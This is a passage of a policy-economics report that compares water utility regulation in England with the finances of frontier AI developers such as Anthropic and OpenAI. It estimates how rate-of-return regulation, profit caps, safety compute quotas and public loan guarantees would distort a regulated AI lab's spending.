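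Ofwat disputes much of this. It says that at the 2019 review it rejected no schemes on the grounds that customers couldn't afford them, and that financially healthy companies could have borrowed or raised equity to maintain their assets. The Commission accepts that until recently the government had encouraged Ofwat to scale back its oversight. Price caps on private companies also can't be the only cause of neglected pipes. Scottish Water is publicly owned, and Scotland found that the company's planned investment had been meeting only 40% of what its assets needed.

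The penalties for poor service wiped out the entire permitted return to shareholders at four companies in the first four years of the 2019 price control. Some companies told the Commission that this had become a "doom loop", in which a struggling company loses the money it needs to improve. The complaint is partly self-interested, since shareholders are supposed to bear such losses, but penalties alone don't get a treatment works repaired. English water companies had many more quality incentives than the American utilities Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka studied, and those incentives weren't enough. They seem to work best for problems like power cuts, which customers notice at once and the company can reduce within a few years.

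The Commission wanted to keep five-year price reviews but stop pooling spending allowances. The regulator would set separate allowances for maintenance, running costs and new investment, so that a company couldn't spend its maintenance money elsewhere. This brings back the risk that companies will favour capital projects. In an industry with decaying pipes, that's probably a smaller danger than neglected maintenance, though the Commission didn't estimate either. The Commission also recommended replacing Ofwat with a single regulator for prices, drinking water and the environment. The regulator's staff would get to know each company, and their judgement would count about as much as statistical models in setting prices.

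The government accepted many of the recommendations in its January 2026 white paper. In September, Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reported that the planned law would also lift old limits on how much of a water company the state may own. The water minister, Hardy (2026), said in the statement *Regional water councils* that mayors and council leaders had been asked to set up eight councils to identify local priorities. Most of the reforms depend on the planned law, which has moved more slowly. On 2 December, the opposition Liberal Democrats complained in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* that the government still hadn't introduced the bill, which it had promised to do by the end of the year.

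In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee gives the new regulator only tentative support and says it is particularly concerned about regulatory capture and weak checks on the regulator's power. Littlechild had hoped to limit capture by leaving the regulator almost nothing to decide. The Commission's plan depends on officials who work closely with each company and use their own judgement. That is probably the only way to find out whether the pipes are sound, but it also gives the companies many more decisions to influence.

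## What market and financial data show about frontier AI developers

Most of the evidence on rate-of-return regulation comes from businesses like English water companies, which have regional monopolies, sell the same product every year and can expect a new pipe to last about a century. Frontier labs are far younger, and until 2026 outsiders knew little about their costs. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, made public in October, and press reports on OpenAI's accounts now give a fair idea of how much a lab has in common with a utility.

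### One lab or several?

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal and running it costs little, so a lab's average cost falls as more people use the model. They expected one or a few producers to dominate the market for the most capable models, but expected intense competition among less capable ones. They thought governments might need to regulate the dominant producers like public utilities.

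Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third of the compute spending went on serving customers. Revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion.

Suppose a lab with sales of $16 billion spends $6 billion on research compute and $3 billion on compute for its customers. It spends 56 cents on compute per dollar of sales. If it took over the customers of an identical rival and the rival's research stopped, it would spend $12 billion on compute and have sales of $32 billion, or 38 cents per dollar. One lab could serve this market for $6 billion less than two labs could.

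The saving is real only if customers don't mind which lab's model they get and the rival's research was pure duplication. Unlike a second set of electricity wires, which is close to duplication, a second lab's research may produce a better model, and a monopolist might do less research. The example also ignores compute shortages. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Extra customers therefore cost more to serve than existing ones, which weakens the economies of scale while compute is scarce.

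In practice, several companies supply frontier AI models. On 6 October 2026, six companies had a model that scored between 55% and 69% on the index of practical tasks in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Google led with 68.9%, followed by Anthropic with 67.0% and OpenAI with 63.1%. Meta, the Chinese company Xiaomi and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were further back. Vipra and Korinek had identified Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the three main producers in 2023, and their prediction that a few producers would lead has held up well so far.

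The leaders have also changed order. The table gives quarterly revenue in billions of dollars, from Nolan and from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | about 3.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

OpenAI's revenue went from about two and a half times Anthropic's to 40% below it. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative revenue, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Calculating market shares would also require comparable revenue figures for Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, all of which sell many things besides models.

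Such a quick reversal is evidence against a natural monopoly, in which the largest firm should be difficult to overtake. But the market may not stay this competitive. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, so investors are funding much of the competition. If they stop, some labs could close or merge, and the economies of scale that Vipra and Korinek described would then favour the remaining labs.

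### Switching and prices

A lab's customers can leave much more easily than a utility's. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or quit with little or no notice.

Customers do seem to move between labs. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slowdown to a run of models that users disliked and an impressive model from OpenAI, though he notes claims that demand is also seasonally weak in those months. It is unclear from company totals whether existing customers switched or new ones chose a different lab.

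PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, takes the opposite view of large customers. It argues that their switching costs last, because a company that has built a lab's model into its software also relies on the lab's integration and support. This is despite its estimate that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, so that a lab ten points ahead today would be about five points ahead within a year. It also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are narrowing the gap. Both views could be right if, for example, a programmer can change models in an afternoon but a bank needs a year. The half-life is an analyst's estimate, and neither view is based on data that track individual customers over time.

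Prices have been falling. Dina credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic reports in its filing that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or roughly 3% of third-quarter revenue.

The price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than that, because new models are usually better as well as cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of output from a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell by more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Many developers could supply that modest level of ability by then, so the figure probably overstates how fast prices fall at the frontier. Customers' bills haven't shrunk in proportion, because they now buy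 far more tokens.

By comparison, British electricity distributors took about 15 years to halve their charges under price caps. The rapid fall in AI prices, the changes in rank and the price cuts aimed at winning customers together suggest that labs had only limited power over prices in 2026. The rapid fall alone doesn't prove this, since a monopoly also cuts its prices when its costs fall sharply.

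### What labs spend their money on

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, more than half of them for computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that compensation averaged about $107,000 per employee per month, which implies around 5,300 employees. Compensation was about a tenth of operating expenses in the third quarter, far less than compute.

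OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of about $21 billion. That excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A limit on the rate of return wouldn't affect a company with losses this large.

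Anthropic is close to breaking even, but how close depends on the measure. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit margin of 15% excluding share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, mostly because its rising valuation increased the value of its convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares). The same kind of accounting charge made up $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025 (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). A regulator would ignore the notes, but would still have to decide how to treat share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders and depends on a share price that regulation would move.

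Even a detailed filing can leave the largest cost unclear. In October, three Fortune articles on the same prospectus put Anthropic's future commitments at up to $567 billion, $630 billion and up to $750 billion, depending on which contracts they counted. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research in the first half of the year, which is more than the total compute bill of $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may include other research spending.

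Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a lab is paying a fair price for compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A high price for compute might compensate a supplier for a generous investment. In this respect, labs' compute contracts resemble the coal contracts Cicala studied more than purchases of gas at a public price.

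### Rented chips that wear out quickly

A utility's profit depends on the capital it owns, and AI labs have so far owned little. Anthropic spent $482 million on capital in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That is about 5% of what it spent on compute over the same period, so it was renting nearly all of its compute.

This is starting to change with Anthropic Direct, a plan in which partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment and in some cases buys the chips. Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Forlini puts the payments on these five-year leases at $125.2 billion, before interest. Anthropic's reasons are commercial. Long-term capacity costs less than short-term compute, and the plan makes Anthropic less dependent on suppliers that are also its rivals.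 So a lab can move tens of billions of dollars between rented and owned compute within a few years, without any regulator encouraging it.

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, about half of it before the end of 2030. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of this is less firm, because it depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or because someone has a right to terminate it. OpenAI's position seems similar, with $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030 according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

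Customers have committed to pay for almost none of this spending. In June, Anthropic's contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned in that quarter alone. Much of its revenue comes from customers who haven't committed to long-term minimum payments like those Virginia requires of data centres, although Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years.

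Demand might keep growing fast enough to cover the commitments, but forecasts have been unreliable over much shorter periods. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Costs are just as unstable relative to sales. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents per dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and about $2.08 two quarters later, so a 2025 test year would have been badly wrong by the summer of 2026.

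Chips also lose value much sooner than power plants. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

The five-year leases are based on a guess about how long chips will be worth using, and companies' guesses differ. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Depreciation on $10 billion of chips is $1.8 billion a year over five and a half years, but $3.3 billion a year over three. Chips can also hold their value longer than expected. The high price of short-term compute in 2026 suggests that working chips were valuable to anyone who could supply them immediately.

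The models themselves may lose value fastest of all. If a lead halves in six to 12 months, an expensive training run produces an asset that loses value much faster than a utility's substation. An older model can still earn money on simpler tasks, though, so its useful life is longer than its time as a leading model.

### Can research effort replace compute?

The Averch–Johnson effect also requires inputs that can replace capital. In an AI lab, the main such input is research and engineering effort, which can produce the same result with fewer chips.

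Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $350 million a year from now. Developing these methods also took compute, because researchers had to test their ideas.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring the trade-off directly. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. An AI model (the "researcher") designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the researcher uses the result to plan the next one. The coding agent is the same for every model. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours in total. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared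 each model with the best expert attempt. A researcher that matches the expert's score with half the experimental compute gets a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, which means it would need about 17 chip-hours where the best expert needed 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 chip-hours down to 9, so the model is probably better than the experts, but it isn't clear by how much. Each of its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores on the same runs show no such acceleration.

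These results are good evidence that judgement can replace compute in small experiments, but much weaker evidence that it can do so across a lab's whole budget. Sherburn gave the models the problems to work on, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can pick the right ones. A lab might not save the same fraction of compute on its largest training run as on a 40-hour experiment. The judgement also comes from a model that runs on chips, so compute is partly replacing compute, which makes the 1962 model's division between capital and labour less clear.

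Anthropic's accounts show how much such savings could be worth. It spent roughly $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. A tenth of that would pay for about 900 more employees for six months at the average cost Kabir calculated. Those employees might not save a tenth of the compute, but the sums are large enough to give a lab a strong reason to look for the right balance between staff and compute. Anthropic also looks for this balance when serving customers. It spent years building software that assigns each task to the most suitable of several kinds of chip, which keeps its compute costs down.

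None of this has led labs to buy less compute. Anthropic spent 382% more on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter than a year earlier. When each chip becomes more productive, a lab that can sell more output or wants a better model has reason to buy more chips. Research effort and compute can therefore be substitutes in producing a given model even as spending on both rises. This growth in spending would also make overspending hard to spot, because a lab with too much compute would look much like one that was simply growing.

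### A utility and a lab compared

In the table, entries marked "measured" come from data, accounts or the terms of a contract or law, and entries marked "judgement" are estimates or interpretations.

| Condition | Power utility | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Single supplier | Yes, within an exclusive territory (measured) | No, six companies were within 14 points on one index in October 2026 (measured); one lab might still be cheaper than several (judgement) |
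| Stable product | Yes, a kilowatt-hour hardly changes (judgement) | No, a lead may halve within six to 12 months (judgement) |
| Observable cost | Mostly, through detailed cost reports, though coal contracts are confidential (measured) | Totals are visible for Anthropic (measured); fair prices for compute are hard to establish (judgement) |
| Long-lived assets | Yes, about 30 years for a gas plant (measured) | No, five years for Anthropic's chip leases (measured); the useful life of chips and models is uncertain (judgement) |
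| Steady demand | Usually, but not from data centres (judgement) | No, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in one quarter and 47% in the next (measured) |
| Substitutable inputs | Yes, as in the choice between scrubbers and cleaner coal (measured); how easily varies by technology (judgement) | Yes in small experiments, where the best model needed less than half the compute (measured); probably also in large training runs (judgement) |

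## Applying the evidence: which distortions would recur at a rate-regulated AI developer

A limit on the rate of return wouldn't yet affect OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither makes enough profit. It would matter for a future lab with few rivals, if a commission set its prices based on its costs. Nobody has regulated a lab this way, so predictions about how one would behave are inferences from the evidence on utilities and from labs' accounts, and some are probably wrong.

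### A lab with $100 billion of compute

Suppose the lab owns $100 billion of compute, its investors need a return of 10%, and the commission allows 12%. Each year the lab earns 2 percentage points more than its cost of capital on the balance at the start of the year. If the chips depreciate evenly over five years, those balances are $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. They add up to $300 billion, so the excess return over the chips' life is $6 billion. For an asset that lasts 40 years, the balances add up to $2,050 billion and the excess return is $41 billion. In general,

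excess return over the asset's life = (s − r) × cost × (life in years + 1) / 2

| $100 billion spent on | Total excess return | Value today at 10% | Excess per dollar held for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asset that lasts 40 years | $41bn | $15.1bn | 2 cents |
| Chips that last 5 years | $6bn | $4.8bn | 2 cents |
| The same chips, replaced every 5 years for 40 years | $48bn | $12.5bn | 2 cents |

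Power lines earn a higher total return than chips only because they stay in the rate base longer. A lab that keeps replacing its chips at the same price earns a similar total.

A lab has to seek approval for replacement chips every five years or so, which lets the commission refuse them or lower the return. A utility, by contrast, can collect an excess return for decades on a line that the commission approved once.

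But the lab can also enlarge its rate base by replacing chips early. Suppose it replaces them every three years instead of five, and the commission lets it recover the $40 billion it hasn't yet depreciated. The average opening balance rises from $60 billion to $80 billion, and the excess return from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year. Customers would pay almost $16 billion a year more in depreciation and return so that the lab could earn an extra $0.4 billion. They would be served by newer chips, so the commission would find it hard to say which replacements were premature.

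Companies already disagree about how long AI chips last, and under rate regulation the assumed lifespan would affect billions of dollars in charges. Spreading the $100 billion over eight years instead of five cuts the first year's depreciation and return from $32 billion to $24.5 billion, which would appeal to a commission worried about current prices. The lab might also prefer eight years, because its excess return over the first five would be $7.5 billion instead of $6 billion. But if the chips are worthless after five years, $37.5 billion of their cost would still be in the rate base. Customers would pay for it under an ordinary prudence test, and shareholders under a strict used-and-useful test. A lab that expected cheaper rivals would argue for a shorter lifespan, to recover its money before customers could leave.

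### Which distortions would return

The table ranks eight distortions by the rough probability that each would be a noticeable problem at such a lab. These probabilities are judgements, and their order is more reliable than the exact numbers.

| Distortion | Rough probability | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews too slow for the product | 95% | Labs' accounts |
| Training runs booked as capital | 85% | The revenue formula, with no direct test |
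| Owning favoured over renting | 80% | The revenue formula and Anthropic's plans |
| Costs shifted between a lab and its cloud affiliate | 75% | Theory and utilities' coal contracts |
| Allowed return set too high | 65% | Decades of utility rate cases |
| Safety work neglected or padded | 60% | Price caps and health insurance |
| Compute favoured over cheaper research effort | 45% | Mixed utility studies and small AI experiments |
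| Underinvestment for fear of price cuts | 30% | Theory and British price reviews |

**Slow reviews.** Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute tripled in two quarters, so prices based on last year's costs would quickly be wrong. If the commission sets a price of $10 per million tokens and the cost falls to $4 within a year, the lab keeps $6 per million until the next rate case. If compute becomes scarce instead, the lab could lose money on every sale. The commission would also have to approve a price for each new model, which might delay its release by months.

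**Training runs.** If a lab treats a $1 billion training run as an operating cost, customers repay $1 billion and the lab earns no excess return. If it spreads the cost over two years, the excess return is $30 million. This reward is small, but the lab can get it just by changing how it records the spending. It could also defend the change, since a model usually earns money for more than a year. Health insurance provides evidence against this kind of relabelling, since insurers under the medical loss ratio rule let claims rise and did little of it. However, a medical claim is much easier to define than the useful life of a model.

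**Owning and renting.** The excess return on $100 billion of chips is worth $4.8 billion on the day the lab buys them, so the lab would buy chips unless renting the same capacity was at least 4.8% cheaper. Buying also moves the risk of obsolescence from the company that rents out the chips to the lab's customers. Anthropic's plans to rely less on rented compute suggest that a lab could respond to this incentive quickly. The commission would have to decide whether a five-year lease counts as capital, and the lab would structure its leases accordingly.

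**Affiliates.** Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud market and warns that they are integrating vertically. Google also develops frontier models. If a commission regulated a lab but not the cloud business under the same owner, the cloud business could charge the lab $11 billion for compute worth $10 billion. The lab's customers would pay the extra $1 billion and the parent company would keep it. To earn the same amount from the gap between a 12% allowed return and a 10% cost of capital, the lab would need another $50 billion of capital.

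A commission could look for a market price to compare, but one would be as hard to find for compute contracts as it was for coal. The white paper *After the AI Crash* proposes "A Glass-Steagall for AI", which would separate algorithms from data centres as the 1933 American law of that name separated ordinary banks from investment banks. The 75% in the table applies only to a lab with a cloud affiliate. The problem would be weaker for a lab whose suppliers own some of its shares, as Anthropic's do.

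**The allowed return.** Utility commissions have probably set returns too high for most of the past few decades, and a lab's cost of capital would be harder to estimate than a utility's. Each percentage point of return would be worth $1 billion a year to the lab in the example. But a regulator could also set the return too low. Suppose investors want an expected return of 10%, and there is a 20% chance each year that the lab fails and they lose everything. They need a return of 37.5% in a year when it survives, so a 12% limit would drive them away. An excessive return is more likely once the lab is established and its risks have fallen, because commissions have been slow to lower returns.

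Without regulation, market incentives will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Rate-of-return regulation could help, because a lab that can charge customers for safety research is no longer at a disadvantage for doing it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the spillovers of safety research among its topics on frontier AI. Cost recovery would partly solve the spillover problem too, since the lab gets its money back even if its rivals use the results.

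Between rate cases, however, every dollar the lab cuts from safety is profit. If its prices include $500 million a year for safety staff and stay fixed for two years, cutting a fifth of the staff adds $200 million to profit. Customers notice a power cut, but they can't see that a safety team didn't run an experiment, just as water customers in England can't see that a pipe hasn't been replaced.

If safety spending earns a return, a lab might pad it. The lab would earn an excess return of $60 million on $1 billion of chips for safety research, but nothing extra on $1 billion of salaries for safety researchers, so it would prefer safety methods that use a lot of compute, whether or not they work best.

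**Compute and research effort.** The Averch–Johnson effect ranks only seventh. Research effort can replace some compute, so the lab could distort its mix of the two. But the reward for favoring chips is smaller because they wear out quickly, and most of the yearly cost of owning them is depreciation, on which the lab earns nothing extra. The lab would choose chips over research effort only if the research saved less than 4.8%, compared with 15.1% for a 40-year asset. Statistical studies haven't firmly established the effect even for utilities, whose assets last much longer. If the lab can book researchers' salaries as part of a training run, research earns the same return as compute and most of the bias disappears.

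A lab might fear that a commission would let it build its data centres and then cut its prices to please customers. Short-lived chips limit the damage, because the lab recovers a fifth of their cost each year and can refuse to replace them. If it did refuse, service would deteriorate within a few years, perhaps while the same commissioners were in office. The danger is greater for buildings and 20-year power contracts. It is also greater for research, because a lab can't sell a failed training run or get the researchers' time back.

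### Why surplus compute is more dangerous than surplus wires

If a utility builds a power line nobody needs, customers lose money and little else happens. But an AI lab with more compute than its customers need would probably use the excess for research, since running chips it already owns costs little more than the electricity. Much of that research would go into more capable models, and some of their capabilities could be dangerous.

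The size of this effect depends on how much extra compute the lab buys. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated that utilities have 3.4% more capital for each percentage point of the gap. Applying that estimate to a lab is guesswork, but a 2-point gap would then mean about 7% more compute. If the lab already used two-thirds of its compute for research, close to Anthropic's share in early 2026, and put all the extra compute into research, its research compute would rise by about 10%. At the pace of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, this would be a small, one-time acceleration equivalent to about five weeks of progress in methods.

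Cost recovery could have a much larger effect. According to Phenomenal World, a guaranteed rate of profit gave American utilities the certainty to build power plants and transmission ahead of demand in the 1950s and 1960s, which helped lower electricity prices. A commission that treated compute the same way could let a lab build far more than its customers had asked for, because customers would bear much of the loss if demand never arrived. Until demand caught up, the lab would have many spare chips and little use for them except research.

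The usual remedies might make this worse. A used-and-useful test deters a utility from building an unneeded power line because the utility can't invent a use for it, but a lab can always start another training run to show the commission that every chip is busy. To prevent this, the commission would have to judge whether the research was safe and worth doing, and price regulators have no experience judging either.

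Surplus compute isn't always harmful, since the lab could use it for safety research or sell it cheaply to hospitals and universities. Whether the lab does so depends on rules about how labs use compute, and a limit on returns doesn't include such rules.

### Could a limit on returns slow the race?

Labs race partly because the winner might make enormous profits. Suppose that spending another $10 billion on compute raises a lab's chance of dominating the market by 10 percentage points. If dominance is worth $200 billion, the extra chance is worth $20 billion, so the lab spends the money. Now suppose a commission will regulate the winner and let it earn 2 percentage points more than its cost of capital. On $200 billion of capital, that excess return is $4 billion a year, or $40 billion in present value. The extra chance is then worth only $4 billion, so the lab doesn't spend the $10 billion.

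This is the best argument that rate-of-return regulation would make AI safer, but it holds only if shareholders pay for the race. If the commission adds the $10 billion to the rate base, customers repay it and the lab also earns an excess return worth almost $0.5 billion. The prize is smaller, but entering the race costs the lab nothing. So a limit on returns would slow the race only if the commission refused to let labs charge customers for racing. To do that, the commission would have to distinguish racing from ordinary research.

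The limit would also have to cover most of the competitors. An American commission couldn't limit the returns of a Chinese developer, and some founders and researchers care more about building advanced AI first than about money. A credible limit on profits would reduce investment even before labs are profitable, because investors fund today's losses in the hope of later profits. This weakens the objection in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that labs have no profits to share yet.

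### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

One frontier lab, OpenAI, did limit its investors' returns. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company that could raise money from investors while the original nonprofit kept control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

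A cap set as a multiple of the money invested is very different from a cap on the yearly percentage return. An investor who receives 100 times the original stake after ten years has earned about 58% a year. If the same payout took 40 years, the return would be about 12% a year. The cap also didn't limit OpenAI's prices or involve a rate base, so it gave the company no reason to prefer chips to researchers. However, the company could still raise the ceiling on total payouts by raising more investment.

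A fixed multiple could also make investors impatient. An investor who has put in $1 billion and can never receive more than $10 billion has no reason to wait for a larger success, and would rather get the $10 billion sooner. Discounted at 10% a year, it is worth $6.2 billion today if it arrives in five years and $3.9 billion if it arrives in ten. Such an investor might push the company to earn money quickly, which supporters of a cap wouldn't want.

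The cap was also easy to relax. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* collects the public information about it. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently meaning for new investors. In 2023, press reports said that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI hadn't confirmed. At that rate, a $10 billion limit becomes about $62 billion after ten years. A limit growing that fast would hardly constrain an investor who needs 10% a year.

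In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) said it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Altman's letter to employees argued that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many competing companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) His argument is consistent with the economics of utilities, where profit limits are meant for monopolies. It was also convenient, because OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told reporters more capital would make acquisitions easier. The company completed the change that October. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit had received shares then worth about $130 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the cap, which is worth less than the shares unless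 OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable.

OpenAI's experience is weak evidence on whether a limit on returns slows a race. In 2019 the company said that, to avoid racing, it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. The race intensified while OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was in force, but the cap was so generous that it may never have affected a decision. The case is stronger evidence that a company can renegotiate a limit it has set for itself when it needs money. A limit set by a commission would be harder to drop, though the commission would face the same pressure if investors stopped funding the lab.

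### Reserving a share of compute for safety

Some writers would control how a lab uses its resources instead of what it earns. In a November 2026 post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd asks labs to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach 205 on an index of AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose because engineers know fairly well what a containment building does, but nobody knows how much safety a given amount of compute provides. ptd also mentions stricter plans, which would often limit all research to less than 20% of compute.

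A minimum share for safety research has the same weakness as the medical loss ratio. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion on research, including $4 billion on safety, and must raise safety's share to 25%. It could move $6 billion from capabilities to safety, which is what supporters of the rule want. It could also keep its $36 billion of capabilities research and raise safety spending to $12 billion. Or it could relabel $6 billion of existing work, such as testing whether a model follows instructions, as safety research. A lab that can pass its costs on to customers would probably keep the capabilities research and raise the total. Each extra dollar of safety spending would then permit another $3 of capabilities research, so the lab would want safety projects that are easy to expand.

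The rule would work better if compute were scarce or the lab's total were fixed, because the lab would then have to take the safety compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this choice for a single planner who divides a lab's compute among safety, capabilities research and customers during a period of rapid AI progress. If the planner can take away 11.5% of customers' services over the period, giving that compute to safety early comes within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested that also allows cuts to research. Research cuts matter more when the planner takes more from customers.

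The model assumes that learning about safety depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount, and that a planner has no reason to relabel other compute as safety compute. Both assumptions favour a share rule. But the result does suggest a conflict with utility law, because a lab with a duty to serve every customer might not be free to move compute from customers to safety when it would help most.

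A minimum share also lets the lab choose which safety topics to study. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 by type of safety research. They found few or no papers on some types and expected companies to continue to have weak incentives to pursue them. One example is multi-agent safety, which studies the risks when AI systems interact with each other. A lab could reach 25% by doing more of the safety work that also improves its products, without studying any of these topics.

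### Public guarantees for AI investment

When a commission adds an asset to the rate base, customers in effect guarantee the investment. Georgia Power's customers are still paying for Vogtle because they can't buy their electricity elsewhere. A lab's customers could leave, so their guarantee would be worth much less. If demand fell, the lab would have to raise prices for its remaining customers, which would drive more of them away, and the lab might then ask the government for help. A government could prevent this by keeping out competitors, but the Civil Aeronautics Board's record is a strong argument against doing so.

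In October 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, which he said would "lower the effective cost of capital". He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American industry (Lehane, 2025). The following month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop", saying federal guarantees would make borrowing much cheaper given the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres. She then withdrew the idea, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

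Altman wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). PYMNTS reports that he distinguished such guarantees from aid to the wider supply chain, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Senator Warren still wrote that she feared OpenAI was preparing to seek guarantees. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website said OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees that could prop up its data centres. That goes somewhat further than Lehane's letter, in which he asked for guarantees mainly for makers of things like transformers and copper, and only for the tax credit for data centres themselves.

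A public guarantee would give a rate-regulated lab more reason to overbuild, because it would widen the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital. Suppose the guarantee lowers the cost of capital in the example from 10% to 8%. If the commission keeps the allowed return at 12%, the excess return on five-year chips doubles from $6 billion to $12 billion. If the commission passes on half of the fall, as utility commissions have done with falls in Treasury yields, the allowed return drops to 11% and the excess is still $9 billion. Taxpayers would bear the risk that the guarantee takes off investors.

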